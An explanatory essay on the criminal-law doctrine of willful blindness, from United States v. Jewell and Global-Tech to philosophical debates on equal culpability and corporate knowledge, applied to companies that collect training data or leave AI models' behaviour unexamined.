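# Willful blindness in automated data collection and AI oversight

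## What is willful blindness, and how does it differ from ordinary ignorance?

Willful blindness is a doctrine of criminal law that applies to people who believe a fact is highly probable and take deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. Many statutes punish only those who act "knowingly", so people could otherwise escape liability by arranging not to know. American courts prevent this by treating willfully blind people as if they had known, following English courts that took up the idea around 1860. Lawyers also call it willful ignorance, deliberate ignorance or conscious avoidance. Accusations of willful blindness now come up in arguments about AI companies, whose software collects far more data than anyone reads and whose models may do things that nobody has tested for.

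The best-known American case began in a bar in Tijuana, where Charles Jewell and a friend met a stranger who gave his name only as Ray. Ray offered to sell them marijuana and, when they declined, offered $100 for driving a car north across the border. The friend refused because the offer "didn't sound right", but Jewell took the car. According to a federal drug agent, Jewell said he had thought there was probably something illegal in it, so he checked the glove box, under the front seat and the trunk before setting off. He found nothing and assumed the border officers wouldn't either. He had noticed what he called "a void" in the trunk but had not looked inside it. The void was a secret compartment containing 110 pounds of marijuana.

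Prosecutors charged Jewell with knowingly importing and knowingly possessing the drug. He testified that he did not know it was there. The trial judge told the jurors that they could convict even if they believed him, provided that his ignorance came solely and entirely from "a conscious purpose to avoid learning the truth". They convicted him, and the US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, which hears federal appeals from the western states, upheld the verdict. (Some reference pages wrongly credit the decision to the Supreme Court.)

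In *United States v. Jewell*, Judge Browning (1976) wrote for the majority and gave a moral and a linguistic reason for treating deliberate ignorance as knowledge. The moral reason was that deliberate ignorance and positive knowledge are equally culpable, a claim philosophers call the equal culpability thesis and still dispute. The linguistic reason was that people ordinarily say they "know" things they are less than certain of, so a person aware of a high probability can be said to act knowingly. Browning also worried that if only positive knowledge counted, drug couriers would make sure never to have it, and many could then truthfully swear to their ignorance.

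### The ladder of mental states

The word "knowingly" mattered so much because criminal law grades offenders by their state of mind. The usual American grading comes from the *Model Penal Code*, which the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars, drafted in 1962 as a model for legislatures. Its four levels, from most to least blameworthy, are purpose, knowledge, recklessness and negligence.

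An invented case shows how willful blindness differs from ordinary ignorance. An engineer needs pictures to train an image-recognition model, and sets a crawler (a program that visits web pages and copies what it finds) to download a folder from a file-sharing site. The folder holds patient photographs stolen from a clinic. Suppose that copying stolen medical records is a crime. The engineer does the same thing in every row below.

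| State of mind | Definition, in short | The engineer |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Doing the forbidden thing is the person's conscious object | Wants stolen patient photographs and picks the folder because it holds them |
| Knowledge | The person is aware that the fact is true | Would be happy with any pictures, but has opened several files, recognised them as the clinic's stolen records, and runs the crawler anyway |
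| Recklessness | The person consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk | Has read a complaint that some folders on the site come from a break-in, thinks this may be one of them, and runs the crawler |
| Negligence | The person should be aware of such a risk and is not | Never wonders where the pictures came from, although the folder's name is "clinic backup" |

Recklessness and negligence both require a gross lapse, well outside what a law-abiding or reasonable person would do. Ignorance that falls short of negligence is blameless. If the folder had come from a respected photo archive with a plausible label and a licence, the engineer would have had no reason to wonder about it. Ordinary ignorance is either blameless or negligent, and in both cases the person suspects nothing.

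The willfully blind engineer has read the complaint, seen the folder's name, and is nearly sure what the files are. A colleague normally opens a sample of every download and writes a note about it, but the engineer asks the colleague to skip this one. No one at the company has seen a patient's photograph, so the engineer does not strictly know what the files contain, but has done more than take a risk.

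In the law-review article *The Willful Blindness Doctrine*, Simons (2022) describes that extra element as a culpable motive, so willful blindness is recklessness plus a bad reason for not finding out. A person who could not have checked, or who justifiably feared for their safety in checking, is at worst reckless. Under the Code, a higher mental state always satisfies a requirement for a lower one, and recklessness is enough where a statute names no mental state. A prosecutor therefore needs the doctrine only for offences that require knowledge and not just recklessness.

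### High probability, and the person who believes otherwise

The Code has its own rule for people like Jewell. Where an offence requires knowledge of a fact, a person who is "aware of a high probability of its existence" counts as knowing it, unless he or she actually believes that it is false. The exception protects any honest belief, even a foolish one. If the engineer opened ten files from the "clinic backup" folder, happened to see ten landscapes and concluded that the name was a joke, the engineer would not count as having known, even if the check was poor.

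The Code's rule does not require a person to have avoided learning the truth. An engineer who is almost certain that the photographs are stolen and runs the crawler anyway has knowledge under the Code. The jury instruction in Jewell's trial did require a purpose of avoiding the truth, but it did not say how probable the truth had to seem.

Anthony Kennedy, then a judge on the Ninth Circuit, criticized that gap in his *Jewell* dissent, which three colleagues joined. He gave the example of a child on holiday in Mexico whose mother gives him a gift-wrapped package, which he takes home fully intending not to learn what is in it. The child is innocent because nothing suggests to him that the package holds drugs. Kennedy also objected that the jurors had not been told about the exception for actual belief, so they might have convicted Jewell of mere negligence, because a reasonable man would have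 searched the car properly. More fundamentally, he objected that the trial judge had allowed a conviction even if Jewell was "not actually aware" of the drug. Kennedy argued that true ignorance, however unreasonable, can never be enough to convict under a statute that requires knowledge.

He has since won on the first two points. The Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction *Deliberate Ignorance* now includes the high probability requirement and the exception for actual belief, and it rules out convicting someone who was simply negligent, careless or foolish. He has lost on the third point, in that court and later in the Supreme Court.

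### The copied fryer

The two-part test that most American lawyers now quote comes from a civil case, the Supreme Court's *Global-Tech Appliances, Inc. v. SEB S.A.* (2011). SEB, a French company, had patented a deep fryer whose outside stays cool. In 1997 the American firm Sunbeam asked Pentalpha, a Hong Kong manufacturer, to supply it with fryers. Pentalpha bought an SEB fryer in Hong Kong and copied everything except the cosmetic features. It then hired a lawyer to check whether its product would infringe any American patent, but did not tell the lawyer about the copying. The lawyer missed SEB's patent and wrote a letter clearing the design. Pentalpha began selling to Sunbeam the same month.

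SEB sued Pentalpha for inducing others to infringe its patent, and the Supreme Court held that inducement requires knowledge of the infringement. There was no direct proof that Pentalpha knew of the patent before April 1998, when it heard that SEB was suing Sunbeam. The lower court had upheld the jury's verdict because Pentalpha deliberately disregarded a known risk. The Supreme Court rejected that standard as too loose and set two conditions for willful blindness. The defendant must actually believe that the fact is highly probable and must take "deliberate actions" to avoid learning of it. Justice Samuel Alito, writing for the majority, contrasted this with a reckless person, who merely knows of a substantial and unjustified risk, and a negligent person, who should have known of such a risk but did not.

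Pentalpha met both conditions. As evidence of belief, the majority pointed out that the company had researched the market, that SEB's fryer was new and sold well, and that Pentalpha thought it good enough to copy. As evidence of avoidance, Pentalpha had copied a model made for sale abroad. Its chief executive, John Sham, held American patents himself and knew that such models usually carry no American patent markings. The most telling fact was that Pentalpha did not tell its lawyer about SEB's design. The majority could think of no motive for this except to "manufacture a claim of plausible deniability". Asked at trial whether the lawyer would have done better knowing about the design, Sham replied only that patent searches are not easy and that he hired lawyers for them.

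Kennedy, by then a Supreme Court justice, was the only dissenter. He wrote that willful blindness is not knowledge and that judges should not broaden a statute by analogy. A person can think it highly probable that a product infringes a patent and still conclude that it does not. He also questioned whether willful blindness is as blameworthy as knowledge. He thought it "not obvious" that a lawyer who avoids learning that a client is lying on the stand is as bad as one who knowingly arranges the lie. He saw no need for the doctrine either, because jurors already infer knowledge from conduct, and hiding the copying from one's own lawyer is strong evidence of having known.

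This last argument is attractive for a case like Pentalpha's, where the evidence of avoidance was also evidence of knowledge. It works less well against Browning's truthful courier, who really does not know. Without the doctrine, jurors could convict that courier only by getting the facts wrong. Whether the courier should be convicted under a statute that says "knowingly" is a separate question, and no one has fully answered Kennedy's point about the role of judges in deciding it. The majority relied mainly on the doctrine's age and its acceptance by nearly every federal appeals court.

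### What counts as a deliberate step

The *Global-Tech* majority said little about what a "deliberate action" is, because Pentalpha's was so plain. Appeals judges have faced less clear cases, and they disagree about what counts.

In *United States v. Giovanetti* (1990), Judge Posner took the strict view. Nicholas Janis, a gambler in the Chicago suburbs, had rented a house to members of a gambling ring, who used it to take bets by telephone. The trial judge gave jurors the "ostrich instruction", the standard direction on willful blindness. Prosecutors defended the instruction by pointing out that the house was just off Janis's route to work, so he could easily have driven past to see what was going on. Posner replied that the ostrich of legend buries its head so as not to see. Janis would have been doing the same if the house had been on his usual road and he had changed his route for fear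 of what he might notice. But he only "failed to display curiosity" and did nothing to keep the truth from reaching him, so he got a new trial.

In the same opinion, Posner allowed that the effort of avoidance might be mental, such as cutting off one's normal curiosity by an act of will. He later regretted that phrase, and in *United States v. Roberto Macias* (Posner, 2015) he called it judges playing psychologist. He ordered a new trial on the drug-conspiracy charge against Macias, who had moved cash for a drug cartel and said he thought it came from smuggling people. Macias had not asked what his employers smuggled, but he had no need or duty to know. It would have been ostrich behaviour if someone had offered to tell him and he had answered "I don't want to know". Posner added that a failure to ask is sometimes so unnatural, or so plainly a breach of duty, that it may be equivalent to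 an evasive step.

In August 2026 the same court, the Seventh Circuit, took up that possibility in *United States v. Carrie Musselman*. Musselman, a chiropractor, owned an Illinois clinic that stuck small pain-relief devices on patients' ears and billed Medicare, the public health insurer, as if surgeons had implanted them. Medicare paid about $6,500 for each device, which cost the clinic at most $500. Six employees separately told her that the billing code looked wrong. She made inquiries, but chiefly with the manufacturer and a consultant it referred her to, despite warnings that sellers were unreliable on this subject. The judges held that an owner in her position had a heightened obligation to look into such warnings, and that asking an obviously unreliable source while leaving better ones untried goes beyond recklessness. They were reviewing only whether the trial judge had acted within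 his discretion, and he had described the case as a close call. Even so, the decision matters for any organisation that commissions a weak inquiry and then relies on the result.

The Ninth Circuit requires less proof. In *United States v. Heredia*, Kozinski (2007) wrote for a majority that upheld the conviction of a woman who had driven her aunt's car to an Arizona checkpoint with 349 pounds of marijuana in the trunk. She said she had begun to suspect drugs only after the last exit, when it was too dangerous to stop. The majority agreed that a choice made under coercion or in an emergency is not "deliberate", but held that prosecutors need not prove that a defendant stayed ignorant in order to have a defence later. On this reading, a free choice not to look can be enough. Simons complains that the *Global-Tech* majority treated the appeals courts as if they all required deliberate avoidance,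 when some did not really require it.

The Max Planck Institute's *Willful Ignorance* explains that under German law, a person who was unaware of a relevant fact did not act with intent, even if the unawareness was their own fault. Some of these cases may still fall under *dolus eventualis*, a form of intent that covers someone who sees a possibility and accepts it. Spain imported the American-style doctrine of willful blindness even though its law also has *dolus eventualis*. The institute's *Blame for Ignorance* notes that some American states have expressly refused to adopt the doctrine.

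### Why automated systems are a hard case

All of these defendants dealt with a car, a house, a product or a bill that someone could inspect, whereas AI developers mostly deal with material in bulk.

A modern AI model gets its abilities from training, in which software adjusts the model's many internal values until it does well on a large collection of examples, called the training set. Developers fill that set using a data pipeline, software that gathers, filters and stores data. Crawlers copy text from web pages, or record the addresses and captions of pictures. Filters then discard duplicates and anything an automatic classifier scores as obscene, garbled or otherwise unwanted, and the pipeline stores the rest. Engineers write the rules and may look at samples and totals, but usually nobody reads every item.

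Once a model exists, its developer can examine it in several ways. An evaluation is a structured test of what the model can do or tends to do. Testers set it tasks, such as breaking into a practice computer network, and score the results, but the model may behave differently in situations they did not think to include. Interpretability methods examine the model's internal workings as well as its outputs, for example by recording the values inside it while it handles a question and searching them for a pattern associated with deception. Many models also write out reasoning, called chain of thought, before they answer. A developer can read this text, have software scan it, or leave it unexamined. Each of these checks takes money and effort, and happens only if somebody decides to do it.

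The deliberate step is hard to find in an automated collection system because not looking is the default. Jewell searched the car and stopped at the compartment. Sham hired a lawyer but withheld the fact the lawyer most needed, and the engineer with the clinic folder had to send a colleague away. But suppose a crawler collects a billion pictures from a million sites for a company that never had anyone open samples. The files go unread whether or not anyone suspects anything. By Posner's standard, the company resembles Janis, whose route to work did not pass the house.

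The belief that *Global-Tech* requires also becomes hard to define. In a separate opinion in *Heredia*, Judge Andrew Kleinfeld gave the example of FedEx, which accepts packages without opening them. It handles so many that some must contain drugs, and it surely realises this, but it does not knowingly carry drugs in any particular package. It skips inspection to save time and money and to avoid offending customers. Kleinfeld feared that the majority's rule would make such businesses felons, and wanted jurors to convict only if the defendant had avoided the truth so as to be able to deny knowing it. His test would clear a developer who leaves data unread purely because reading it is expensive. It would also be hard to apply, since a developer can nearly always point to the expense, which will often be a real reason even if not the only one. For a company, it is also unclear whose reasons count.

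People can still take deliberate steps to avoid knowing. A manager can switch off a filter that keeps raising alarms, or tell a contractor to report totals and no examples. The step can also be a standing arrangement. Kennedy's *Jewell* dissent mentions an old illustration, the innkeeper who arranges never to go into his own back room and so never sees the gambling he believes is taking place there. A pipeline without an inspection stage could be such an arrangement if someone who already suspected what it was collecting left the stage out for that reason. If nobody suspected anything, or if the stage was missing for other reasons, blame has to rest on the failure to look alone. Under the *Model Penal Code*, a failure to act, with no action alongside it, can create liability only where the law imposes a duty to act. A company that collects data or trains a model is acting, but a charge that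 it blinded itself by leaving the results unexamined still depends, as it did for Musselman, on whether it had a duty to examine them.

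## Why blame someone who chose not to know as much as someone who knew?

Judge Browning upheld Jewell's conviction partly because he thought deliberate ignorance was as culpable as positive knowledge, but he offered little argument for this, and few others have either. Husak and Callender (1994), in *Wilful Ignorance, Knowledge, and the "Equal Culpability" Thesis*, found perhaps one explicit attempt, in a textbook by Rollin Perkins and Ronald Boyce. Perkins and Boyce reasoned that no honest person would avoid learning the facts for fear of discovering that a plan was illegal. This shows that the avoider is dishonest, but not how much blame they deserve, since some dishonest people are much worse than others.

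The problem would disappear if choosing not to look were itself a way of knowing, as Browning's linguistic reason suggested. Husak and Callender test that idea with two men, Smith and Jones, who each find a gem and believe, correctly and on the same evidence, that it is a diamond. Smith has no way to check. Jones has a ruby and knows that a diamond will scratch it, but he doesn't try this because he doesn't want to know. Jones has no more evidence than Smith, so if Smith doesn't know that his gem is a diamond, neither does Jones. Many people who avoid looking already have enough evidence to know, but for the rest, courts need some other reason to treat ignorance as knowledge.

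### What the thesis claims

The usual argument begins with the premise that some crimes require knowledge because people who act knowingly deserve more blame than people who merely take a risk. Courts add the equal culpability thesis, which holds that someone who chose not to find out is as blameworthy as someone who knew, and they infer that they may convict both of the same crime. Husak and Callender accept the thesis but reject that inference.

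The legal philosopher Sarch gives the most careful statement of the thesis in *Criminally Ignorant* (2019). He compares two people who both do what a crime forbids and differ only in that one knows the incriminating fact and the other is willfully ignorant of it. The unrestricted version of the thesis holds that the willfully ignorant person is always at least as culpable as the knowing one. The two people must be otherwise identical. If a court asked only whether the defendant was as culpable as somebody who could be guilty of the crime, it could convict a slightly lazy accountant of knowingly assisting fraud. The accountant might easily deserve as much blame as a secretary whose boss bullies her into knowingly helping with a fraud, because she deserves little.

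Sarch also uses a wider definition of willful ignorance than the Supreme Court's two-part test for willful blindness. He requires serious suspicion and a deliberate failure to take reasonably available steps to find out, but not a belief that the fact is highly probable. Husak and Callender explain why with an example. A stranger offers to pay three tourists to carry suitcases home but won't say what is inside. When they hesitate, he promises that all the suitcases but one are empty. Each tourist can then think that his own suitcase is probably empty. The one who turns out to be carrying drugs still seems willfully ignorant, because he had good reason to be suspicious and didn't look.

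The thesis is easy to believe in some pairs of cases. Greenberg, in *Review of Criminally Ignorant*, describes a shoe-shop owner whose friend offers him brand-name trainers very cheaply. The owner suspects that they are stolen but asks nothing, because he wants the profit and fears that his friend will sell to someone else. He seems no better than if his friend had admitted the theft. Sarch's own example is the head of a car company who suspects that managers are faking emissions tests. When his advisers offer to investigate, he tells them to spend the money on the new headquarters and never to mention the matter again. He seems about as bad as a chief executive who read the findings of an investigation and kept selling the cars.

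Other pairs are less convincing, including Kennedy's example of the lawyer with a lying client. Hellman (2009), in *Willfully Blind for Good Reason*, argues that such a lawyer may be right not to find out, and that the same is true of a doctor who treats pain and suspects that a patient is exaggerating. If Hellman is right about either case, the unrestricted thesis is false, and its defenders have to say which kinds of chosen ignorance it covers.

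### Motives, counterfactuals and good reasons

Husak and Callender define a willfully ignorant person as someone who has a well-founded suspicion but fails to use some reliable, quick and ordinary way of checking it, because they consciously want to keep a defence against blame or liability. They include the motive because the definition would otherwise cover people who are merely lazy or incurious. According to Sarch, some federal appeals courts have required such a motive, but most have not.

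The shoe-shop owner is a problem for this account. He was thinking about his profit, not about what he would tell the police, so he fails the motive condition. Yet he seems no better than a buyer who kept quiet because he was thinking about the police. Sarch also objects that motives seldom affect guilt in criminal law, though they can affect the sentence.

Even where all their conditions hold, Husak and Callender decline to endorse the thesis. They expect some willfully ignorant people to be as bad as those who know, some better and some worse. They suspect many are better, because in a drug operation only the courier can realistically stay ignorant, and the organisers deserve more blame. This reasoning may hold for smuggling, but it doesn't apply well to a large company, where junior staff handle the material and the person giving the orders can most easily avoid seeing it.

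David Luban, a legal philosopher, proposed a different test in his article *Contrived Ignorance* (1999), based on what the person would have done if they had known. If the shoe-shop owner would have bought the trainers anyway, his ignorance didn't affect what he did, and it seems fair to blame him as if he had known. He deserves less blame if he would have refused them.

But the law does not usually punish people for what they would have done. Agule's *Review of Alexander Sarch's Criminally Ignorant* gives Sarch's example of a vandal so malevolent that he would have committed an act of terrorism given the chance. We punish him only for the vandalism. Luban's test also favours someone who avoided learning the truth because they would have stopped if they had learned it, and it isn't obvious that this person deserves less blame.

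Hellman's test is whether the choice to stay ignorant was justified. This distinguishes the lawyer and the doctor from the drug courier without anyone having to examine their hidden motives. But a choice can be unjustified and still not very bad. Suppose a warehouse manager threatens to sack any worker who asks what is in the boxes, which contain stolen goods. The threat may not justify a worker's failure to ask, but it partly excuses it. It would not excuse a worker who already knew the goods were stolen and shipped them anyway. A restriction on the thesis therefore has to depend on how bad the failure to look was, not just on whether it was wrong.

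### The duty to inform oneself

Sarch's restriction does this. He holds that people who suspect that something they plan to do will harm interests the law protects have a duty to inform themselves, meaning a duty to take reasonable steps to learn whether the suspicion is true. Nobody has a general duty to go about investigating the world. As Child (2021), in *Knowledge by any other name*, sets out the conditions, the person must foresee the risk, know that they could look into it without undue harm, and decide not to. Weightier considerations can override the duty, for example if investigating would be too costly. (How much inspection it demands in practice is a question for later.)

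The restricted thesis keeps the strict comparison between two people who are alike in everything but knowledge. It applies only when the ignorant person's willful ignorance involves "a sufficiently culpable breach of the duty to reasonably inform oneself", a phrase from Sarch's book quoted in *How to theorise about the criminal law* (Webster, 2021). Under the thesis, the ignorant person is then at least as culpable for the act as the person who knew. In all other cases, the ignorant person may be guilty of nothing worse than recklessness.

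Sarch still has to explain why recklessness plus a breach of duty is as culpable as knowledge. He measures culpability by how much disregard a person's conduct shows for other people's protected interests. He assumes only as much disregard as is needed to explain why an otherwise decent and rational person would have acted that way.

Suppose a builder is about to knock down a shed and suspects that someone may be sleeping inside. If he can't check and goes ahead anyway, he shows some disregard for that person's life. He shows more if he could have checked by opening the door, because he has then passed up two chances to protect the person, first by not looking and then by not stopping the demolition. Sarch thinks that when checking is very easy and there is no good reason not to, this combined disregard can match that of a builder who knows someone is there.

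Both failures must concern the same interests. If the builder also failed to check whether his lorry's insurance had expired, that would be a further fault, but it would not bring his blame any closer to that of someone who knowingly kills a sleeper.

Agule finds this argument appealing but thinks it proves too much. In Agule's variation on the real case, Jewell meets the stranger in Ensenada, over 100 kilometres from the border, and has no way to find out what is in the car. Several times on the drive he thinks the car probably contains contraband, and each time he keeps going. Because he had many chances to stop, by Sarch's reasoning he shows more disregard than a man who drives for five minutes, and perhaps as much as one who knows. Yet he never avoided learning anything, and convicting him of a crime that requires knowledge seems wrong. Agule suspects a better theory would give some special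 role to the fact that knowledge and chosen ignorance both concern what a person believes.

Many reckless people could stop and check at the moment they act. Child worries that if each of them breaches the duty by carrying on, a great deal of ordinary recklessness would count as knowledge. An arsonist who hasn't looked into every room of a building might count as knowing that someone was inside. Sarch can answer that only a sufficiently culpable breach counts, but he gives no scale for culpability, so a judge or jury would have to decide how much is enough.

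### One team lead, three reasons

The four accounts disagree most clearly about people who do the same thing for different reasons. Suppose it is a crime to knowingly copy private medical records. A team lead at a company building a language model has a large archive of scraped text. She has received two complaints that it includes therapists' notes on their patients, copied without permission. She suspects the complaints are correct and could find out in an hour by reading a small sample. Instead, she tells her staff not to open the files and adds the archive to the training set. The complaints are in fact correct. A second lead in the same position reads the sample, recognises the notes and uses the archive anyway.

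She might have any of three reasons. She may think her staff shouldn't read strangers' therapy notes. She may not want to spend an hour on it with a deadline coming. Or she may want the company to be able to say that nobody knew.

| Is she as blameworthy as the lead who read the sample? | Privacy | Cost | Deniability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motive (Husak and Callender) | No, she wasn't trying to keep a defence | No, for the same reason | Possibly, since all their conditions hold |
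| What she would have done (Luban) | Probably not, if her concern for patients would have made her drop the archive | Only if she would have used it anyway | Only if she would have used it anyway |
| Good reason to stay ignorant (Hellman) | No, if privacy really required ignorance | Yes, since an hour is a poor excuse | Yes |
| Duty to inform oneself (Sarch) | Yes, if she could have checked without exposing patients and her failure was bad enough | Yes, if the failure was bad enough | The same answer as for cost |

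The largest disagreement is over whether it matters why someone chose not to know. A lead who skips an hour's work because she is busy and one who skips it to protect the company leave the patients equally exposed. Husak and Callender distinguish between the two, and Sarch does not. Sarch seems to be right where patients are concerned, because the busy lead's more innocent frame of mind does nothing for them. But setting out to defeat a later investigation is worse in some way, and it is hard to explain how without considering motive. Sarch allows that motive may matter at sentencing. Webster replies that sentencing is such a large part of criminal law that no one can say motives generally don't matter to criminal law.

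Privacy is a respectable reason for the lead not to look, but it doesn't justify going ahead without checking. She could have asked the person who complained for details, or had a program count phrases typical of clinical notes without showing anyone the text. If there was no decent way to check, she could have left the archive out. On Sarch's definition, anyone who acts in willful ignorance is at least reckless, so she may still deserve a good deal of blame even on the accounts that blame her less than the lead who knew.

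Suppose that checking really would have invaded patients' privacy, but she never thought of that and only wanted deniability. Does the privacy concern justify her ignorance even though it wasn't her reason for not checking? Webster reports that Mark Dsouza, one of Sarch's critics, has argued that motive can affect whether a justification is valid. If so, a company could not defend an order not to look by finding a respectable reason afterwards.

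### Yaffe's calculation

Yaffe (2018), in *The Point of Mens Rea*, argues for a form of equal culpability that doesn't rely on a duty to inquire. In his view, the law cares about knowledge because acting knowingly reveals how little weight a person gives to other people's interests. He puts this into a simple formal model, which we can illustrate with numbers for the team lead.

Let *s* be the weight she gives the patients' interests relative to her own, where 1 means equal weight and 0 means none. Using the archive is worth 10 units to her. She thinks there is a 50% chance that the notes are private, in which case using the archive does 100 units of harm to the patients.

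- A lead who knows that the notes are private goes ahead only if 10 is more than 100*s*, so her *s* is below 0.1.
- A lead who suspects it and cannot check faces an expected harm of 50. She goes ahead only if 10 is more than 50*s*, so all we can infer is that her *s* is below 0.2.

Yaffe also gives wrongdoers the benefit of the doubt by crediting them with the highest *s* that fits their conduct. On this account, the lead who knows is therefore more culpable than the one who cannot check.

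Another lead could check with no effort or expense, but she knows she couldn't bring herself to use the archive if the notes turned out to be real. If she checks, she has a one-in-two chance of keeping her 10 units and no chance of harming anyone, so checking is worth 5 units to her. If she doesn't check, she gets 10 minus 50*s*. She prefers not to check only if that is more than 5, which means her *s* is below 0.1, the same limit as for the lead who knows.

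With *B* for the benefit, *H* for the harm and *p* for its probability, the condition is *B* − *spH* > (1 − *p*)*B*, which simplifies to *s* < *B*/*H*. The probability cancels out, so on this argument the suspicion need not be strong. The result also contradicts Luban's, because this lead would have stopped if she had known, and Yaffe gives her no credit for that.

The equality holds only under certain conditions. If checking is a burden of 2 units to her, the limit on *s* rises to 0.14. At 5 units it reaches 0.2, and she is no worse than someone who had no means of checking. The accuracy of the check also matters, in a way Yaffe calls surprising. Suppose a scanning tool wrongly flags one clean archive in five. Refusing to run it then shows only that her *s* is below 0.12, because she has a reason to avoid the tool that is unrelated to harming patients, namely that she might lose a clean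 archive. If the tool never raises a false alarm but misses one bad archive in five, the limit goes back to 0.1. So an avoider can offer a tool's false positives as a partial excuse, but not its false negatives.

A less welcome result is that a bigger reward makes a wrongdoer look better. If the archive were worth 20 units to the lead instead of 10, the limit for knowing misuse would double to 0.2, as though a large bonus were a mitigating factor. The calculation for the avoider also works only if the truth would have stopped her. A lead who would have used the archive regardless loses nothing by running a free check, so we learn nothing more about her from her not running it.

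Greenberg thinks it may be better to ask why chosen ignorance fails to excuse than to ask, as everyone else has, what makes it as bad as knowledge. Suppose you run over a neighbour's dog that was asleep under your parked car. You did it because you didn't know the dog was there, which excuses you. If you were too drunk to notice the dog, you also didn't know, but your drinking, rather than your ignorance, explains what happened. Likewise, the shoe-shop owner bought the trainers because he wanted a profit, not because he didn't know they were stolen.

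The suggestion works well for him if he would have bought them anyway, but less well for Yaffe's team lead. She would have dropped the archive if she had known, so her ignorance is part of why she used it.

### Convicting the ignorant of acting "knowingly"

Even if the thesis is true, at least in Sarch's restricted form, Husak and Callender argue that courts may not rely on it. Under the principle of legality, a court may punish people only for what a law already forbids. Many theorists think an assassin who misses is as bad as one who kills, but no one would let a court convict the first of murder, because nobody has died. Likewise, if a statute uses the word "knowingly", a court cannot accept something equally bad in place of knowledge. Husak and Callender compare accepting a substitute to the Nazi rule that let judges punish an act no statute covered by applying the statute that fitted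 it best.

They also distrust the circumstances in which American courts took up the doctrine. Most of the recent convictions they knew of were for drug offences, and Browning had cited Congress's aim of fighting a growing drug problem. If "knowingly" means less when judges are alarmed about a particular crime, the word gives defendants little protection. Simons likewise calls the assumption that judges may stretch the word this way largely unexamined.

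Husak and Callender argue that Congress should not make recklessness enough for a conviction, because importers of legal goods from drug-producing countries often realise that drugs might be hidden in a shipment, and they would all have to search or risk prosecution. They propose instead a separate, less serious offence for people who suspect they are committing a crime and fail to take reasonable steps to find out. The team lead would be guilty of refusing to check, even if the archive had turned out to be harmless. This describes what she did more accurately than a conviction for knowingly copying medical records. But it would give the patients' lawyers a weaker charge, and courts would still have to decide which checks were reasonable.

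Sarch answers that legislatures can write the doctrine into statutes where judges have overstepped. A 1988 American drug law already does something like this. It protects owners from losing vehicles used in drug offences, unless they were willfully blind. Agule doesn't think legislation fully solves the problem. If reckless conduct of the relevant kind is already a crime, a court can convict the person of that and impose a heavier sentence for the refusal to look. If it isn't a crime, an imputation rule makes someone who has committed no offence guilty of a serious one, using a meaning of "knowledge" that ordinary people don't share.

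English law may avoid the conflict. According to Webster, Dsouza argues that courts in England and Wales plausibly treat willful blindness as a rule of evidence. On that view, a defendant's choice not to look is evidence that they knew, but jurors who think the defendant didn't know must acquit. This is close to what Kennedy wanted in *Global-Tech*. But Greenberg thinks that under English law the shoe-shop owner could be guilty of handling stolen goods even though he neither knew nor believed that they were stolen.

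Child accepts that many willfully ignorant people may deserve similar punishment to those who know, but denies that they deserve the same label, because hiding from a decision about breaking the law is different from facing it and deciding to break the law. Child would prefer new offences that describe the whole course of conduct, and cites the growing number of British corporate offences of failing to prevent wrongdoing. If a company leaves its data unexamined, such an offence would also avoid the difficulty of finding somebody who "knew".

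### Ignorance that nobody quite chose

All of these accounts require a deliberate choice not to find out, but many professionals can stay ignorant without making one. Sarch (2017), in *Beyond Willful Ignorance*, considers lawyers and accountants who benefit when they fail to notice a client's fraud. They can arrange their work so that they are unlikely to notice it, aware of the risk that they will stay ignorant but not aiming to. Sarch calls this reckless ignorance. He argues that if courts let willful ignorance substitute for knowledge because it is equally culpable, then to be consistent they must do the same for reckless ignorance when it is bad enough.

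One lapse is not enough for this. Under what Sarch calls the Iterated Reckless Ignorance Principle, as Child explains, a person must breach the duty at least twice and then act recklessly. As with the builder and the shed, each missed chance suggests a little more disregard. A team lead could meet these conditions without ever telling anyone to leave files closed. Suppose she plans to have staff sample each new archive but never makes time for it, although complaints keep arriving and she realises each time that she may never learn whether they are true. She does not want to stay ignorant, but after the fifth archive it is hard to believe that she cares much about the patients.

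The extension would cover more of automated data collection than the existing doctrine does, but it makes the objections to Sarch's addition harder to answer. Child points out that Sarch now requires people only to have contemplated the later act, not to have planned it, which weakens the link between the failure to check and the harm. Child also asks how to count the breaches. Five skipped samples are easy to count when a person put off each one. But if an engineer built a pipeline without a sampling stage, and it has since taken in thousands of archives while nobody reconsidered the design, it is unclear whether anyone has breached the duty once, thousands of times or not at all.

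## Who counts as knowing when a company's software does the work?

When a crime requires knowledge and the defendant is a company, a court has to decide whose knowledge counts. Courts have normally looked at what the company's people knew. Perrier (2025) points out in *Operationalising Extended Cognition* that courts developed their rules when information technology was rudimentary. Software can now collect, sort and score material that nobody at the company has seen.

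### Counting what employees know

American federal courts usually treat a company as knowing whatever an employee learns on the job, under a rule called *respondeat superior* (Latin for "let the master answer"). The Supreme Court applied the rule to crime in 1909, when it upheld the New York Central railroad's conviction because an assistant traffic manager had paid illegal rebates to sugar shippers. The employee can be junior, but must have been acting within the job and at least partly for the company's benefit.

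English courts have traditionally asked what the company's "directing mind and will" knew, meaning the few people who run it. In *Tesco Supermarkets Ltd v Nattrass* (1972), a Tesco shop had advertised cheap washing powder but charged a customer full price because the shop's manager hadn't noticed that the cheap packs had run out. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, cleared Tesco. It did not attribute the manager's fault to the company because he was one of hundreds of shop managers and not part of its directing mind. In 2023 Parliament widened the rule for economic crimes to include senior managers.

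A third approach adds up what different employees know. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a customer had repeatedly withdrawn more than $10,000 in cash by handing a teller several smaller cheques at once, and the bank had not filed the reports required for withdrawals of that size. The trial judge told the jurors that if one employee knew one part of the reporting rules and a colleague knew another, the bank knew both. A federal appeals court upheld the bank's conviction, reasoning that companies split knowledge among employees when they divide up work, and should not escape liability because no single employee knew everything.

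These approaches give different answers about the crawler that copied a clinic's stolen photographs. Suppose nobody at the company has opened the folder. Under the American employee rule, the company knows what the pictures are only if some employee found out another way, for instance from the person who complained. An employee's willful blindness can also count as the company's, so the engineer who told a colleague to skip the check could make the company liable. Under the traditional English rule, the engineer's state of mind would not be enough, and a prosecutor would have to prove that a director knew.

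Collective knowledge, which combines what different employees know, helps the prosecutor when the facts are scattered among them. An engineer may know only that the crawler is copying a certain folder, while a complaints clerk knows only that the folder came from a break-in. Together they know that the company is copying stolen files. But if no complaint arrived and nobody looked, there is no knowledge to combine, because a pipeline can store facts on a company's servers without anyone learning them.

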